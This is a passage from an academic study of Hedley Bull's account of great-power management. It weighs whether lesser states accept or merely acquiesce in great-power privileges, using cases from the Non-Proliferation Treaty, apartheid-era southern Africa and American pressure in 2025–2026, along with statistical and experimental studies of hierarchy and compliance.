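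The South Caucasus is the closest case to a great power ceasing to manage a region. Russia brokered the 2020 ceasefire between Armenia and Azerbaijan and sent about 2,000 peacekeepers. The peacekeepers stood aside when Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, and they left the following year. Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a peace agreement in Washington in August 2025. Armenia's main complaint was that Russia had failed to protect it, and Russia had few troops to spare from Ukraine. Russia's reduced strength and its failure to provide protection explain the end of its management there at least as well as a loss of acceptance does.

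On 24 February 2025, the third anniversary of the invasion, the General Assembly again called for a Russian withdrawal. This time 93 states voted in favour, 18 voted against and 65 abstained. The United States joined Russia in voting against. On the same day the Security Council adopted an American text that called for an end to the war without naming Russia as the aggressor. Ten members supported it, including Russia, and five European members abstained.

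The fall from 141 votes to 93 suggests that condemnation of the invasion depended partly on which other great powers were behind it. It does not show that 48 governments had come to think the invasion rightful, since most of the lost votes became abstentions or absences, and a state could have many reasons for avoiding a quarrel with Washington. The vote is still awkward for Bull, because if lesser states penalise a breach heavily only when a rival great power organises and subsidises the effort, the distribution of power explains much of what he attributed to acceptance.

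The invasion made it harder for Russia to manage its own region and ended its role in part of that region, but it did not make Russia an outcast among more distant states.

### American pressure on neighbours and allies in 2025 and 2026

In its December 2025 national security strategy, the American government claimed pre-eminence in the Western Hemisphere under a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century warning to European powers to keep out of the Americas. On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked targets in Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. President Trump said the United States would run the country for a time, but in practice Maduro's vice-president took over and dealt with Washington under threat of further force.

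Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay joined Spain in rejecting the operation against Maduro, while Argentina's president applauded it. None of the critics had the means to reverse it. Many of Maduro's neighbours believed he had lost the 2024 election he claimed to have won, so few of them wanted to defend him along with the rule against intervention.

Some governments had already withheld help on a smaller scale. When American forces began sinking boats suspected of carrying drugs in 2025, Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence about such vessels because it thought the attacks unlawful. The American government denied the report. If it was accurate, this is the kind of consequence Hurd would expect, since a navy that can sink boats on its own may still need its allies' intelligence to find them.

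Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, was a harder test because the United States was pressuring its own ally. Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) describes open American threats against Denmark. In January several European governments sent small military contingents to Greenland. Trump announced tariffs on eight of them, to last until the United States could buy the island. The European Parliament then suspended work on a trade agreement with the United States, and share prices fell sharply. On 21 January Trump ruled out using force and withdrew the tariff threat, citing a framework for a future agreement that he had discussed with NATO's secretary-general.

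The European response probably mattered, but it is unclear which part did. The American president may have retreated because allies no longer found his conduct tolerable, because the European Union could retaliate, or because investors were alarmed. Luxembourg could object to the threat as strongly as Germany did, but its retaliation alone would have had less effect.

The day before that retreat, Canada's prime minister gave an account of why lesser states had gone along with American leadership. Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, told the World Economic Forum that countries like his had known the story of a rules-based order was partly false. The strongest states exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them and enforced trade rules unevenly. Canada kept quiet because American hegemony helped provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security.

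Carney compared this conduct with a story by Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president. Havel described a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his window each morning to avoid trouble, without believing it. Because every other shopkeeper does the same, the system appears to have support that it lacks. The greengrocer's behavior is what this subject calls acquiescence. Carney's description of Canada is more mixed, since Canada also profited from the order and still professes many of its principles.

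If Carney was right, much of what looked like acceptance of American leadership was self-interest with a polite explanation. That favours Ikenberry's account of a bargain, and Carney himself said that "this bargain no longer works". But a politician who wants to change his country's policy has a motive to describe the old one as a pretence, and Canadian officials in 1995 may have believed more of that explanation than their successors now acknowledge.

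The speech also gives some support to Bull's advice to leave privileges unstated. Carney said the fiction that the rules applied to everyone had been useful. Canada could tolerate American exemptions while both governments kept up that fiction. Once a great power openly used tariffs and supply chains to apply pressure, he argued, its partners could no longer pretend that integration benefited both sides.

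Canada's actions were more modest than the speech's talk of rupture. Carney said his government had signed twelve trade and security agreements on four continents in six months, joined the European Union's arms-purchasing arrangements, and reached new partnerships with China and Qatar. It planned to double defence spending by the end of the decade. It was also working with other members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, on buyers' clubs that would reduce their dependence on a few suppliers of critical minerals. But he called Canada's commitment to NATO's mutual defence clause "unwavering", and about three-quarters of Canadian goods exports went to the United States in 2024.

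A few days later Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a trade deal with China. Carney replied that Canada had no intention of negotiating a free trade agreement with China. The exchange supports a point Carney had conceded in his speech, that great powers "can afford for now to go it alone" because they have the markets and military capacity to dictate terms.

Carney expected the United States to feel the consequences of its pressure gradually, as allies diversify and buy what he called insurance. That would make management harder without ending it. Each new supplier or arms contract also slightly weakens a great power's hold over its partners, even if the next American government shows more restraint, because few states will scrap a port or a weapons factory they have paid for. Bull's charge that the superpowers depended too little on the world economy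 therefore needs some adjustment. By 2026 American pressure worked largely through other states' economic dependence on the United States, and such pressure encourages them to reduce that dependence.

### Whether coercion is itself irresponsible

Bull assumed that great powers must sometimes use force to uphold order and that lesser states would tolerate this if the great powers otherwise behaved well. Several rising powers dispute this assumption. Gaskarth examined what Brazil, China and India said in the Security Council from the start of 2011 to the start of 2016, a period that included the wars in Libya and Syria. He found 245 statements that explicitly mentioned responsibility, used related words such as "accountable" or "guardian", or described conduct as responsible or reckless.

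All three governments accepted that the Security Council had the main responsibility for peace and security, but they objected to its taking up climate change, which they thought belonged to bodies in which every state had a say. Lesser states had responded similarly at San Francisco, where they were readier to accept a privilege if it was tied to a task that needed the great powers.

China, India and Brazil also described a hasty resort to force as irresponsible. China went furthest, telling the Council in 2013 that it "opposes the use of force in international relations". India said that force should be a last resort and cited its experience of sending more than 170,000 peacekeepers to 43 of the 64 United Nations operations by 2014. Brazil tried to work out when force was permissible. In proposing "responsibility while protecting", it accepted that force was sometimes necessary but sought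 tighter legal and political control over those who used it. Brazil also said that a single civilian casualty was too many, a standard that Gaskarth thinks would make almost any military operation irresponsible.

Gaskarth finds the Brazilian and Indian positions more coherent than the Chinese one. Like most English School writers, he thinks a society needs some coercion to uphold its rules, and he asks how China would stop a genocide by dialogue alone. He notes that China's defence budget grew by an average of 12.9 per cent a year between 1989 and 2010, which is hard to reconcile with a general rejection of force. He warns that China risks becoming a "great irresponsible" in Bull's sense.

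Gaskarth's criticism depends on a premise that China rejects. A government that thinks outside force usually makes civil wars worse will regard a veto as responsible, and China could cite events in Libya after 2011 as evidence. Speeches in the Council show how diplomats wanted to justify their votes, which may differ from why they cast them. Gaskarth observes that China began to describe its own contributions in detail only after others had attacked its vetoes. He also notes that India has used force in its own region.

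The disagreement exposes a conflict between two of Bull's requirements for great powers, that they act in crises as part of their special duties and that they show restraint. When Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria in July 2012, Britain accused them of failing in their responsibilities as permanent members. China complained that a few countries were eager to interfere in others' affairs and "fuel the flames". A great power that refused to intervene lost acceptance with some states, but it would have lost acceptance with others if it had intervened.

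Rising powers accept some great-power management. India's peacekeepers work under the authority of the UN Security Council, usually with the host government's consent. Great powers supply few of the soldiers for such missions and could not easily replace the countries that do. They can bomb a country without India's approval, but if they want Indian troops to keep the peace there afterwards, they have to fight the kind of war after which India is willing to help.

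### Whether lesser states put order before justice

Bull's earlier work complicates his condition about just change. In *Order vs Justice in International Society* (1971), reprinted by Bell and Thatcher, he separated demands for justice by who would hold the rights. Some concern states and nations, such as demands for equal sovereignty, while others concern individuals, and a few concern the good of mankind as a whole. An order made by states can accommodate the demands of states fairly easily, but demands on behalf of individuals are more disruptive because governments coexist partly by keeping quiet about how each treats its own citizens.

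The political scientist Ali Mazrui wrote that African and Asian states wanted to put human rights before peace and security. Bull disagreed. He thought these states would put justice first in particular cases that closely affected them, but were no more willing than Western states to see the whole structure of coexistence collapse. They pressed for the rights of black South Africans, for example, but not for those of Tibetans in China or Nagas in India.

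If Bull was right about this, great powers can refuse many demands before they endanger order, because even lesser states that object need borders that others respect and promises that others keep. The 1977 claim must then be narrower than it sounds. Great powers that refuse just change may lose acceptance of their special role without damaging most of the rules that all states share. Nuclear weapons, the world economy and southern Africa, all close to Bull's own concerns, offer three tests of this.

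### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly favours the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 by letting them keep their weapons for the time being. The other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civil nuclear energy and a promise, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Bull's 1971 essay offers a way to defend such an arrangement. He distinguished arithmetical justice, which gives everyone the same rights, from proportionate justice, which distributes rights unequally to suit a purpose. He then asked whether justice might sometimes require discrimination between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Hoffmann reports that Bull did not think the treaty strictly just, but believed that the need to stop the spread of nuclear weapons must sometimes override demands for justice. Bull also blamed the superpowers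 for continually expanding their arsenals, which encouraged other states to want the same weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's original term was 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. This gave the non-nuclear states a chance to demand a better bargain. More than 100 of them had sponsored a proposal to make the treaty permanent, and the conference did so without a vote. In exchange, it adopted both a programme that called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests, to be ready by 1996, and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

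The nuclear powers kept only part of the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States began signing the test ban in 1996, but the American Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force. The conference on the Middle East that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members had agreed to hold in 2012 did not take place. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

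Many non-nuclear states eventually lost patience. In July 2017, 122 of them voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained, while the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies stayed away. The treaty came into force in 2021, and more than 70 states, none of them nuclear-armed, have joined it. It clearly and publicly shows that a large group of lesser states regards the privilege of the five as wrongful.

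Yet these states remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 2025 only North Korea had announced that it was leaving, and it did so to build nuclear weapons. The simplest explanation is self-interest. A government in Jakarta or Mexico City gains far more from its neighbours staying non-nuclear than from an American promise to disarm, and leaving the treaty in protest would put that benefit at risk.

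Resentment has caused other problems. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, drew up an additional protocol that gives its inspectors wider access. Brazil declared in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions of this kind until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. But few states followed Brazil's example, and more than 140 have brought the protocol into force. Brazil also wanted to protect its enrichment technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed document. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied.

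Force can only partly replace acceptance in enforcing the treaty. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The attack destroyed equipment, but Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the inspectors, which made it harder to know what was left and much harder to track Iran's few hundred kilograms of enriched uranium.

The broken promises have therefore made the nuclear order somewhat harder to manage but have had little effect on how many states obey its central rule. This counts against the strong version of Bull's claim, because for more than half a century the great powers have run an openly unequal arrangement, met only some of the demands for change, and kept nearly every member.

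### The New International Economic Order

In May 1974 the General Assembly adopted a declaration calling for a New International Economic Order. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, wanted higher and steadier prices for their raw materials, easier access to rich countries' markets, cheaper technology, debt relief, and the right to nationalise foreign companies on their own terms. Oil exporters had roughly quadrupled their prices over the previous winter, which suggested that producers of other materials might be able to raise theirs too.

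The declaration passed without a vote, although the United States and several other rich countries recorded objections. In December the Assembly approved a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. Opponents included the United States, Britain and West Germany. The opponents and abstainers accounted for most of the markets and capital that the charter was meant to open up.

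Rich countries then conceded some minor points. In 1975 the European Community gave 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries duty-free entry for most of their goods and a fund to compensate them when export earnings fell. From 1979 the world trade rules permanently allowed preferences for developing countries. Negotiators also agreed to create a common fund to stabilise commodity prices, but it began work only in 1989, with a fraction of the money its supporters had proposed. Rich countries did not concede the main demands, which were for a change in who controlled world trade and finance.

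Order survived the demands of developing countries. Hoffmann notes that Bull read these demands as reformist rather than revolutionary, and Bull was right. Governments that denounced the world economy in New York kept borrowing from its banks and applying to join its organisations. The coalition was also weaker than its votes suggested, because higher oil prices enriched a few members and impoverished many others. After Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not service its debts, dozens of developing countries had to accept conditions from the International Monetary Fund that directly contradicted the programme of 1974.

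The loss of acceptance changed little in this case, because the states that felt wronged needed credit and export markets more than the great powers needed their approval. Much of their compliance in the 1980s was plainly acquiescence rather than acceptance. A defender of Bull could say that the rich countries had conceded just enough, through trade preferences and aid, to contain resentment, but nobody can tell how much was enough except by observing that order survived.

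### Southern Africa

Demands for racial justice had more success. Ralph (2016), in *Another Revolt Against the West?*, explains that Bull came to see racial equality as one of five themes in a long revolt against Western dominance, along with equal sovereignty, the end of colonial rule, economic justice and cultural liberation. Bull thought newly independent states had changed the moral and legal climate partly through "the prestige of numbers", since they could claim to speak for most of mankind.

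For many years, the lesser states' numbers alone were not enough to change the great powers' policy toward South Africa. In 1963 the Security Council asked states to stop selling arms to South Africa, but it did not oblige them to, and France remained a major supplier. In October 1974 the United States, Britain and France vetoed a proposal to expel South Africa from the United Nations. The General Assembly responded by refusing to let the South African delegation take part in its work, a decision within its power that no permanent member could veto.

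In September 1977 Steve Biko, a leader of the Black Consciousness movement, died from injuries received in police custody, and the South African government soon banned many of its opponents' organisations. On 31 October the three Western powers vetoed African proposals for wider sanctions. Four days later they joined a unanimous vote for a compulsory arms embargo, the first mandatory sanctions the Security Council had imposed on a member of the United Nations. This limited concession gave African states a real measure, which the Western powers had resisted for 14 years, while protecting Western trade and investment.

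South Africa already made many of its own weapons and found ways around the embargo, but it could not easily replace its most advanced aircraft. By 1988 it had lost air superiority over Angola, where Cuban pilots were flying newer Soviet fighters.

African states could also retaliate economically against Western policy. On the eve of a Commonwealth summit in Zambia in August 1979, Nigeria nationalised British Petroleum's oil interests, citing the company's dealings with South Africa. The summit was about to discuss white minority rule in Rhodesia, and Margaret Thatcher's government had been considering recognising a settlement there that excluded the main guerrilla movements. At the summit Thatcher agreed to a new conference with all the parties, which led to free elections and Zimbabwe's independence in 1980. Her foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, had already been pressing her in that direction,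 so the nationalisation was probably not decisive.

Soviet and Cuban involvement in Africa gave the Western powers a further motive to oppose white rule. From 1975 Cuban troops with Soviet weapons fought South African forces in Angola, and the longer white rule lasted, the more easily the Soviet Union could present itself as Africa's ally. According to Hoffmann, Bull considered the Reagan administration's policy of "constructive engagement" with South Africa morally and strategically mistaken, and attributed it to Cold War obsessions. In 1986 the US Congress imposed economic sanctions on South Africa over Reagan's veto.

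Great-power management recovered in southern Africa when it served the change that African states had demanded. In December 1988 Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed agreements under which South Africa would give up Namibia and Cuban troops would leave Angola. American diplomats had mediated, and Soviet officials had encouraged their allies to settle. Namibia became independent in March 1990. South African losses and the easing of the Cold War made the agreements possible, but it is hard to imagine African governments helping the superpowers carry out a settlement that kept Namibia under white rule.

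For about fifteen years, the refusal of racial justice thus made southern Africa harder for Western powers to manage, though it never ended their influence there. Much the same majority in the General Assembly had asked for a new economic order and received little. One difference is that an arms embargo required far less of rich countries than control of commodity prices would have. The demand to end apartheid was also simpler. Finance ministers disagreed about the just price of copper, but by 1977 hardly any government outside South Africa would defend apartheid in public, and a growing number of Western voters wanted their governments to act against it.

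## Statistical studies of states under a leading power

The nuclear bargain, the New International Economic Order and the end of white rule in southern Africa each turned out as they did for several reasons. Researchers can hold some of those reasons constant by comparing many states, for example countries that are equally rich and equally close to Washington. But no government publishes a figure for how legitimate it considers another state's role, so researchers have counted things that might accompany acceptance, such as foreign troops, arms purchases and answers to opinion polls.

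### Lake's measures of subordination

David Lake, an American political scientist, made the best-known attempt to measure hierarchy between states in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). He treats hierarchy as a dominant state's authority over some of a weaker state's decisions, from very few to a great many. In *Regional hierarchy* (2009), Lake explains that this authority rests on an exchange in which the dominant state provides order and the subordinate state's citizens treat its commands as binding. He therefore wants to measure acceptance as part of hierarchy.

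Lake measures subordination to the United States separately in security and in economics. *Rules and Enforcement*, a set of teaching notes on his 2007 article, explains that the security index for 1950 to 2000 combines a country's alliances with the number of American troops stationed there per head of population. The index counts only independent alliances, which Wikisum's *Hierarchy in international relations*, a set of student notes, defines as alliances with states that are not themselves allied with the dominant state. Lake treats a country with several such allies as less subordinate because it has other protectors to turn to. His economic measures are how closely a country ties its currency to the dollar and how much it depends on American trade.

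Lake's main finding in his 2007 article is that states in hierarchical relationships spend a significantly smaller share of GDP on defence than other states do. He concludes that they trade some sovereignty for protection. In his 2009 book, he adds that subordinate states are more open to trade and more likely to join US-led wars. Lake thinks that joining such a war, even with a token force, is partly a way of acknowledging the leader's authority.

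Lake's finding that states under American protection spend less on defence is stronger than it may look. American troops tend to be stationed in dangerous places, and countries in danger usually spend more on their armed forces, as South Korea did for decades, which should push the figures the other way. But a government protected by another country's army has an obvious reason to spend less on its own, whatever it thinks of the protector's rights.

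The other results have similar problems. South Korea kept about 50,000 troops in Vietnam at the height of the war, but the United States paid for them, and the South Korean government feared losing the American troops on its own soil. If trade openness means total trade relative to the size of the economy, trade with the United States counts towards both the cause and the effect, so some of the correlation is built in. The currency measure can also mislead. China held its currency at a nearly fixed rate to the dollar from the mid-1990s until 2005 to help its exporters, without conceding any authority to Washington.

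*Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* objects more generally that accounts of consent-based orders tend to idealise them and neglect threats and inducements. It proposes distinguishing domination from coercion, drawing on republican political theory, which holds that a person with a kind master is still unfree because the master could stop being kind. Similarly, a state that its protector never threatens may still shape its policy around what the protector could do. If so, the absence of visible coercion in Lake's data would be poor evidence of consent.

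### Peace among a great power's customers

Bull thought that a great power could use its preponderance to keep its weaker neighbours from fighting one another. Beardsley, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchy and the Provision of Order in International Politics*, tested something close to this with data on sales of heavy weapons from 1960 to 1999. A computer algorithm sorted the world's states into communities that traded many weapons internally and few with outsiders. The researchers then measured how unequal each community was:

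*H* = Σ(*C*max − *Ci*) / (*N* − 1)

Here *Ci* is state *i*'s centrality score in the arms trade, *C*max is the highest score in the community, and *N* is the number of states in it. In an invented community of five where one state scores 10 and the rest score 0, *H* is 10. If the scores are 10, 8, 8, 8 and 6, *H* is 2.5. In 1999 the community that included the United States was the most hierarchical.

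Beardsley and colleagues examined whether a pair of states had a militarised dispute in a given year, using 390,914 observations. They controlled for distance, wealth, democracy, alliances, relative strength and other factors. Neighbouring states in the same, maximally hierarchical community had a risk of conflict more than 50 per cent lower than neighbours in different communities. The reduction came from pairs of subordinate states and did not clearly extend to disputes between the leading state and its customers. The reduction held when they excluded the community led by the United States.

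They attribute this to dependence on the seller, not to belief. An air force that flies American jets needs American parts, munitions and training, and changing supplier would take many years and a great deal of money. The seller can use this dependence to restrain its customers. Communities based on ordinary trade, where buyers can switch more easily, had more internal conflict, and hierarchy had no significant effect on it. Customers for arms can still leave, but with serious consequences. After Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system, the United States expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019.

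The published coefficients support a narrower conclusion than the headline figure. In the first of six versions of the model, each extra point of hierarchy adds 0.004 to the log-odds of a dispute between states in different communities. For states in the same community, a second coefficient of −0.004 cancels this out. At a hierarchy score of 300, near the top of the scale, the odds of a dispute between states in two such communities are about 3.3 times the odds for two flat communities, while the odds within a community are roughly the same as in a flat one. Most of the gap between the odds within and between communities therefore comes from higher odds between them, although the coefficients are rounded, so the odds within a community may also change modestly. In two of the six versions, the cancelling coefficient is not statistically significant. When Beardsley and colleagues compared whole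 communities instead of pairs of states, the more hierarchical ones tended to be more peaceful, but some of those estimates were not significant either.

The study's chief weakness is that arms sellers choose their customers. A government that doesn't want its weapons used on both sides of a war will prefer buyers who are unlikely to fight each other, so peace may lead states to share a supplier as well as result from it. Beardsley and colleagues mainly use the example of Egypt and Israel, which have not fought a war since 1973 and both buy American arms with American aid. That aid helped secure the 1979 peace treaty, but by then Egypt's president had already decided to make peace. Still, if sharing a supplier does make war less likely, a great power can perform one of the tasks on Bull's list by controlling the supply of spare parts, whether or not its customers accept its role.

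### Foreign opinion and the war in Iraq

Goldsmith and Horiuchi's *In Search of Soft Power* (2012) came closer to measuring attitudes. It used polls from 58 countries, taken between June 2002 and May 2003, that asked whether American foreign policy had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on the respondent's own country. It measured opinion as the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones. It then looked at three things the American government wanted from other governments in 2003: troops for Iraq, an agreement not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and votes in the General Assembly on matters the State Department had listed as important.

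| What the government did in 2003 | 29 countries with less favourable opinion | 29 countries with more favourable opinion | Model's estimate, from low to high opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent troops to Iraq | 21% | 55% | 0.2% to 64.1% |
| Brought a court agreement into force | 10% | 31% | 0.8% to 5.6% |
| Voted with the United States (share of votes) | 52% | 51% | 47.5% to 55.8% |

The last column shows what the model predicts as opinion rises from one standard deviation below average to one above, with eleven other factors, such as aid, trade, alliances and wealth, held at their averages. Goldsmith and Horiuchi had expected opinion to matter most on issues the public noticed. Newspapers outside the United States ran about ten times as many articles on the Iraq war as on the court, and usually more than twenty times as many as on the General Assembly.

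Bulgaria and Turkey illustrate the mechanism. The size of the opposition to American policy mattered more here than the number of supporters. Both governments wanted to help the United States, and about 15 per cent of people in each country thought well of its policy. But 66 per cent of Turks thought the policy harmful, compared with 28 per cent of Bulgarians. Most Bulgarians had no strong view. Bulgaria's parliament approved participation by 165 votes to none, while Turkey's refused to admit American troops.

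The estimate for troops is probably too large. Only 22 of the 58 countries sent any, and the model uses twelve variables to explain which ones did, so a few countries may determine the result. Adding the other variables raises the coefficient on opinion from 1.9 to 10.3, which also suggests that it is unstable. Spain, the Netherlands and South Korea all sent troops although public opinion in each was strongly negative. Spain's government lost an election in March 2004, and its successor brought the troops home.

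The direction of the effect on troops is more secure. Leaders who had privately decided to join the war may have persuaded their voters before announcing it, so Goldsmith and Horiuchi dropped the poll taken after the invasion. Opinion still predicted who sent troops. It also did so in a second test, with only 25 countries, which used general liking for America and Americans to isolate the part of opinion that leaders were less likely to have manipulated. The effect on court agreements disappeared in both tests. An earlier study by Robert Keohane and Peter Katzenstein had found no link between opinion and support for the war, but it counted every member of the American government's "coalition of the willing", including states that contributed no soldiers.

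The wording of the poll is a bigger problem for Bull's argument than the statistics are. People who say American policy is good for their country are reporting a benefit, and a self-interested government would cooperate for the same reason. The study shows that foreign publics can limit what their governments do for a great power on a prominent issue, but not whether those publics or their governments thought the United States had a right to lead.

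### Approval of the great powers in 2025 and 2026

More recent polls cover more countries and show a sharp fall in approval of the United States. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter, 2026) reports Gallup surveys from more than 130 countries in 2025, which asked people whether they approved of each power's leadership. Median approval of American leadership fell from 39 to 31 per cent in a year, and disapproval reached a record 48 per cent. Approval fell by ten points or more in 44 countries, many of them American allies, and by 39 points in Germany.

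Pew Research Center (2026) asked 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026 about their confidence in particular leaders to do the right thing in world affairs. News Times' *New survey finds decline in trust of US among key allies* (2026) gives the figures for the Chinese and Russian presidents.

| Country | Median approval of its leadership, 2025 | Median confidence in its president, 2026 |
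|---|---|---|
| Germany | 48% | not included here |
| China | 36% | 34% |
| United States | 31% | 23% |
| Russia | 26% | 31% |

The columns are not directly comparable because the countries and the questions differ. Pew also asked for opinions of the countries themselves. *China tops US in global favourability for first time* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, in 20 countries with figures for every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58 to 36 per cent, while China's rose from 32 per cent to nearly half. More people favoured the United States than China only in India, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, Poland and South Korea. Five of those six rely on American military support against a neighbour or rival, which again suggests that interest influences the answers.

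These figures are weak evidence of whether states accept a great power's role, partly because governments, rather than the public, make treaties. Gallup's *US Leadership Approval* records that approval of American leadership in NATO countries fell by 14 points in 2025 to 21 per cent, only about ten points above approval of Russia's. Yet in June of that year those countries' governments agreed at The Hague to aim for the much higher military spending that President Trump had demanded. They may have been acquiescing, securing protection from Russia, or preparing to manage without the United States. The poll cannot distinguish these motives because it did not survey the people who made the decision.

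The questions also concern a leader's conduct more than a country's role. Median approval of American leadership was 49 per cent in 2009, Barack Obama's first year as president, and 30 per cent in 2017, Donald Trump's first. The United States had its seat on the Security Council and much the same alliances in Europe and Asia in both years. Schulman (2026), in *International views of the U.S. and its president are increasingly correlated*, finds that in all 36 countries Pew surveyed, people who trust Trump on world affairs have a better opinion of the United States than those who don't. This link was much weaker under Joe Biden and in Trump's first term. A drop in the country's ratings may therefore increasingly reflect dislike of its president.

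People can like a country because it does not try to manage them, and Germany is the clearest example of a country that is well liked but has no special role. It has been the best-liked of the four powers in Gallup's polls for nine years in a row, but other states have not given it a permanent seat on the Security Council, and few people would expect it to settle a war in Asia.

Polls are still useful as a warning. If Goldsmith and Horiuchi are right, a president whom 76 per cent of people in the median country distrust will find it harder to persuade even friendly governments to send soldiers to an unpopular war. He may have much less difficulty with requests that voters never hear about.

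### Why acceptance is hard to measure

The troops a lesser state hosts, its alliances and its arms purchases show that it depends on a great power, or at least has dealings with one, but not whether it accepts the great power's role. East Germany hosted more than 300,000 Soviet troops and had few other allies to turn to, so measures like Lake's, applied to Moscow, would rank it among the most subordinate states in the world whether or not its government or people thought this proper.

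Compliance with requests is another possible measure of acceptance, but as Hurd argued, states may comply from fear, interest or a belief in the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all states accept the great power's role and half acquiesce, and that 90 per cent of both groups comply when it is watching. Seeing a state comply then leaves the chance that it accepts the role at one half. If 80 per cent of the accepting states but only 30 per cent of the others comply when nobody is watching, the chance that a complying state accepts the role rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 73 per cent. Ordinary compliance data mix the two situations but contain far more cases in which the great power was watching, because governments record what they monitor.

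Support for the whole order, such as joining its institutions and defending them in speeches, looks like better evidence, but relying on it can make the argument circular. Goodhart objects that scholars too often treat orders that enjoy consent as legitimate and orders that provoke a backlash as having lost legitimacy. Their explanation then cannot fail, because they have used the outcome to measure its cause. Inferring legitimacy from how long an order lasts is circular in the same way. Goodhart adds that people argue about policy even within orders they think legitimate, especially democratic ones, so dissent is no better as evidence that they have stopped accepting the order. France, for example, left NATO's military command but stayed in the alliance, and a simple count of defiant acts would not distinguish this from leaving the alliance.

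Asking people directly avoids this circle, but Goodhart points out that honest answers are hard to get in repressive countries, that a representative sample of everyone subject to an international order is hard to assemble, and that historical cases have no polls. His solution is to study whether leading states justify their position by results, a shared identity or an ideology. Researchers can observe these justifications even for ancient empires, but they show only what the leading state hoped others would believe. The Soviet Union justified its interventions in Eastern Europe by the common interests of socialist countries, and after 1989 few people there defended the argument.

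### A design that could separate acceptance from acquiescence

A better study would look for a moment when a great power loses the ability to punish some states but not others. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before the change, establish what officials in each state privately think of the great power's role, through confidential interviews or, for older cases, opened archives. The questions should separate whether the role is rightful from whether it is useful.
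2. Find an event that weakens the great power's hold over some of these states for reasons unrelated to their opinions.
3. Choose requests that take effort to fulfil and that the great power rarely checks, such as searching cargo or tracing a bank account.
4. Compare how often each group fulfils such requests before and after the event.

The following figures, again invented, show a result that would favour Bull.

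| Group of states | Requests fulfilled before | Requests fulfilled after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting, hold weakened | 80% | 74% | −6 points |
| Accepting, hold unchanged | 80% | 78% | −2 points |
| Acquiescing, hold weakened | 80% | 50% | −30 points |
| Acquiescing, hold unchanged | 80% | 78% | −2 points |

Cooperation fell by 2 points even among states whose situation did not change. Allowing for that decline, the great power's loss of its hold lowers cooperation by 4 points among states that accept its role and by 28 points among those that acquiesce. The 24-point difference is an estimate of how much acceptance protects cooperation when states have less to fear. If cooperation fell by 28 points in both groups, officials' beliefs about the role would seem to make no difference.

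The event removes only the punishment. To separate acceptance from self-interest, the study also needs an event that reduces the benefits, such as a general cut in aid. Habit is another possible explanation, because a customs office may keep following an old procedure that no one has thought to cancel. Studying responses to new kinds of request, for which no procedure exists, would help rule it out.

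Natural experiments are rare, because great powers usually choose where to withdraw and lesser states often push them out. For example, in June 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines buried Clark Air Base in ash, and the United States gave it up. Three months later the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have kept the American naval base at Subic Bay. The eruption was unrelated to Filipino opinion but the vote was closely tied to it, and a researcher studying Philippine cooperation in the following years could not easily separate their effects. Survey experiments avoid this problem by assigning conditions at random, but to individuals rather than governments.

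## Experiments on authority, approval and compliance

Survey and laboratory experiments can give two authorities the same powers and vary only the source of those powers. If people then obey one authority more readily, its powers cannot explain the difference. Most of these studies let some people elect an enforcer or vote for a rule, impose the same enforcer or rule on others, and compare the two groups. Voting is a convenient way to produce some acceptance, although the two are not the same.

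### The public-goods game

Many of these experiments use the public-goods game. In the version used in Tyran and Feld's *Why People Obey the Law* (2002), three players receive 20 points each and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common account. Each point in the account pays half a point to every player. If all three contribute everything, the account holds 60 points and each player earns 30. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player keeps everything while the other two contribute everything, that player earns 40 and the contributors earn 20 each. Whatever the others do, a player earns half a point more by keeping a point than by contributing it.

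Contributing all 20 points leaves a player 10 points worse off after the return from the account, so a fine for contributing less makes full contribution profitable only if it exceeds 10 points. Tyran and Feld tested a mild fine of 4 points and a severe one of 14 on students at the University of St. Gallen. The students played anonymously, with no later rounds in which a good reputation could benefit them. The experimenters imposed the fines on 42 students and let another 60 decide on them by majority vote within their groups.

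| Fine | Average contribution when imposed | Average contribution when chosen by vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 38% | 64% | 26 points |
| 14 points | 93% | 96% | 3 points |

Students who faced no fine contributed 30 per cent, so the imposed mild fine had almost no effect. The same fine worked much better when a group had voted for it. When a group voted it down, contributions averaged only 22 per cent.

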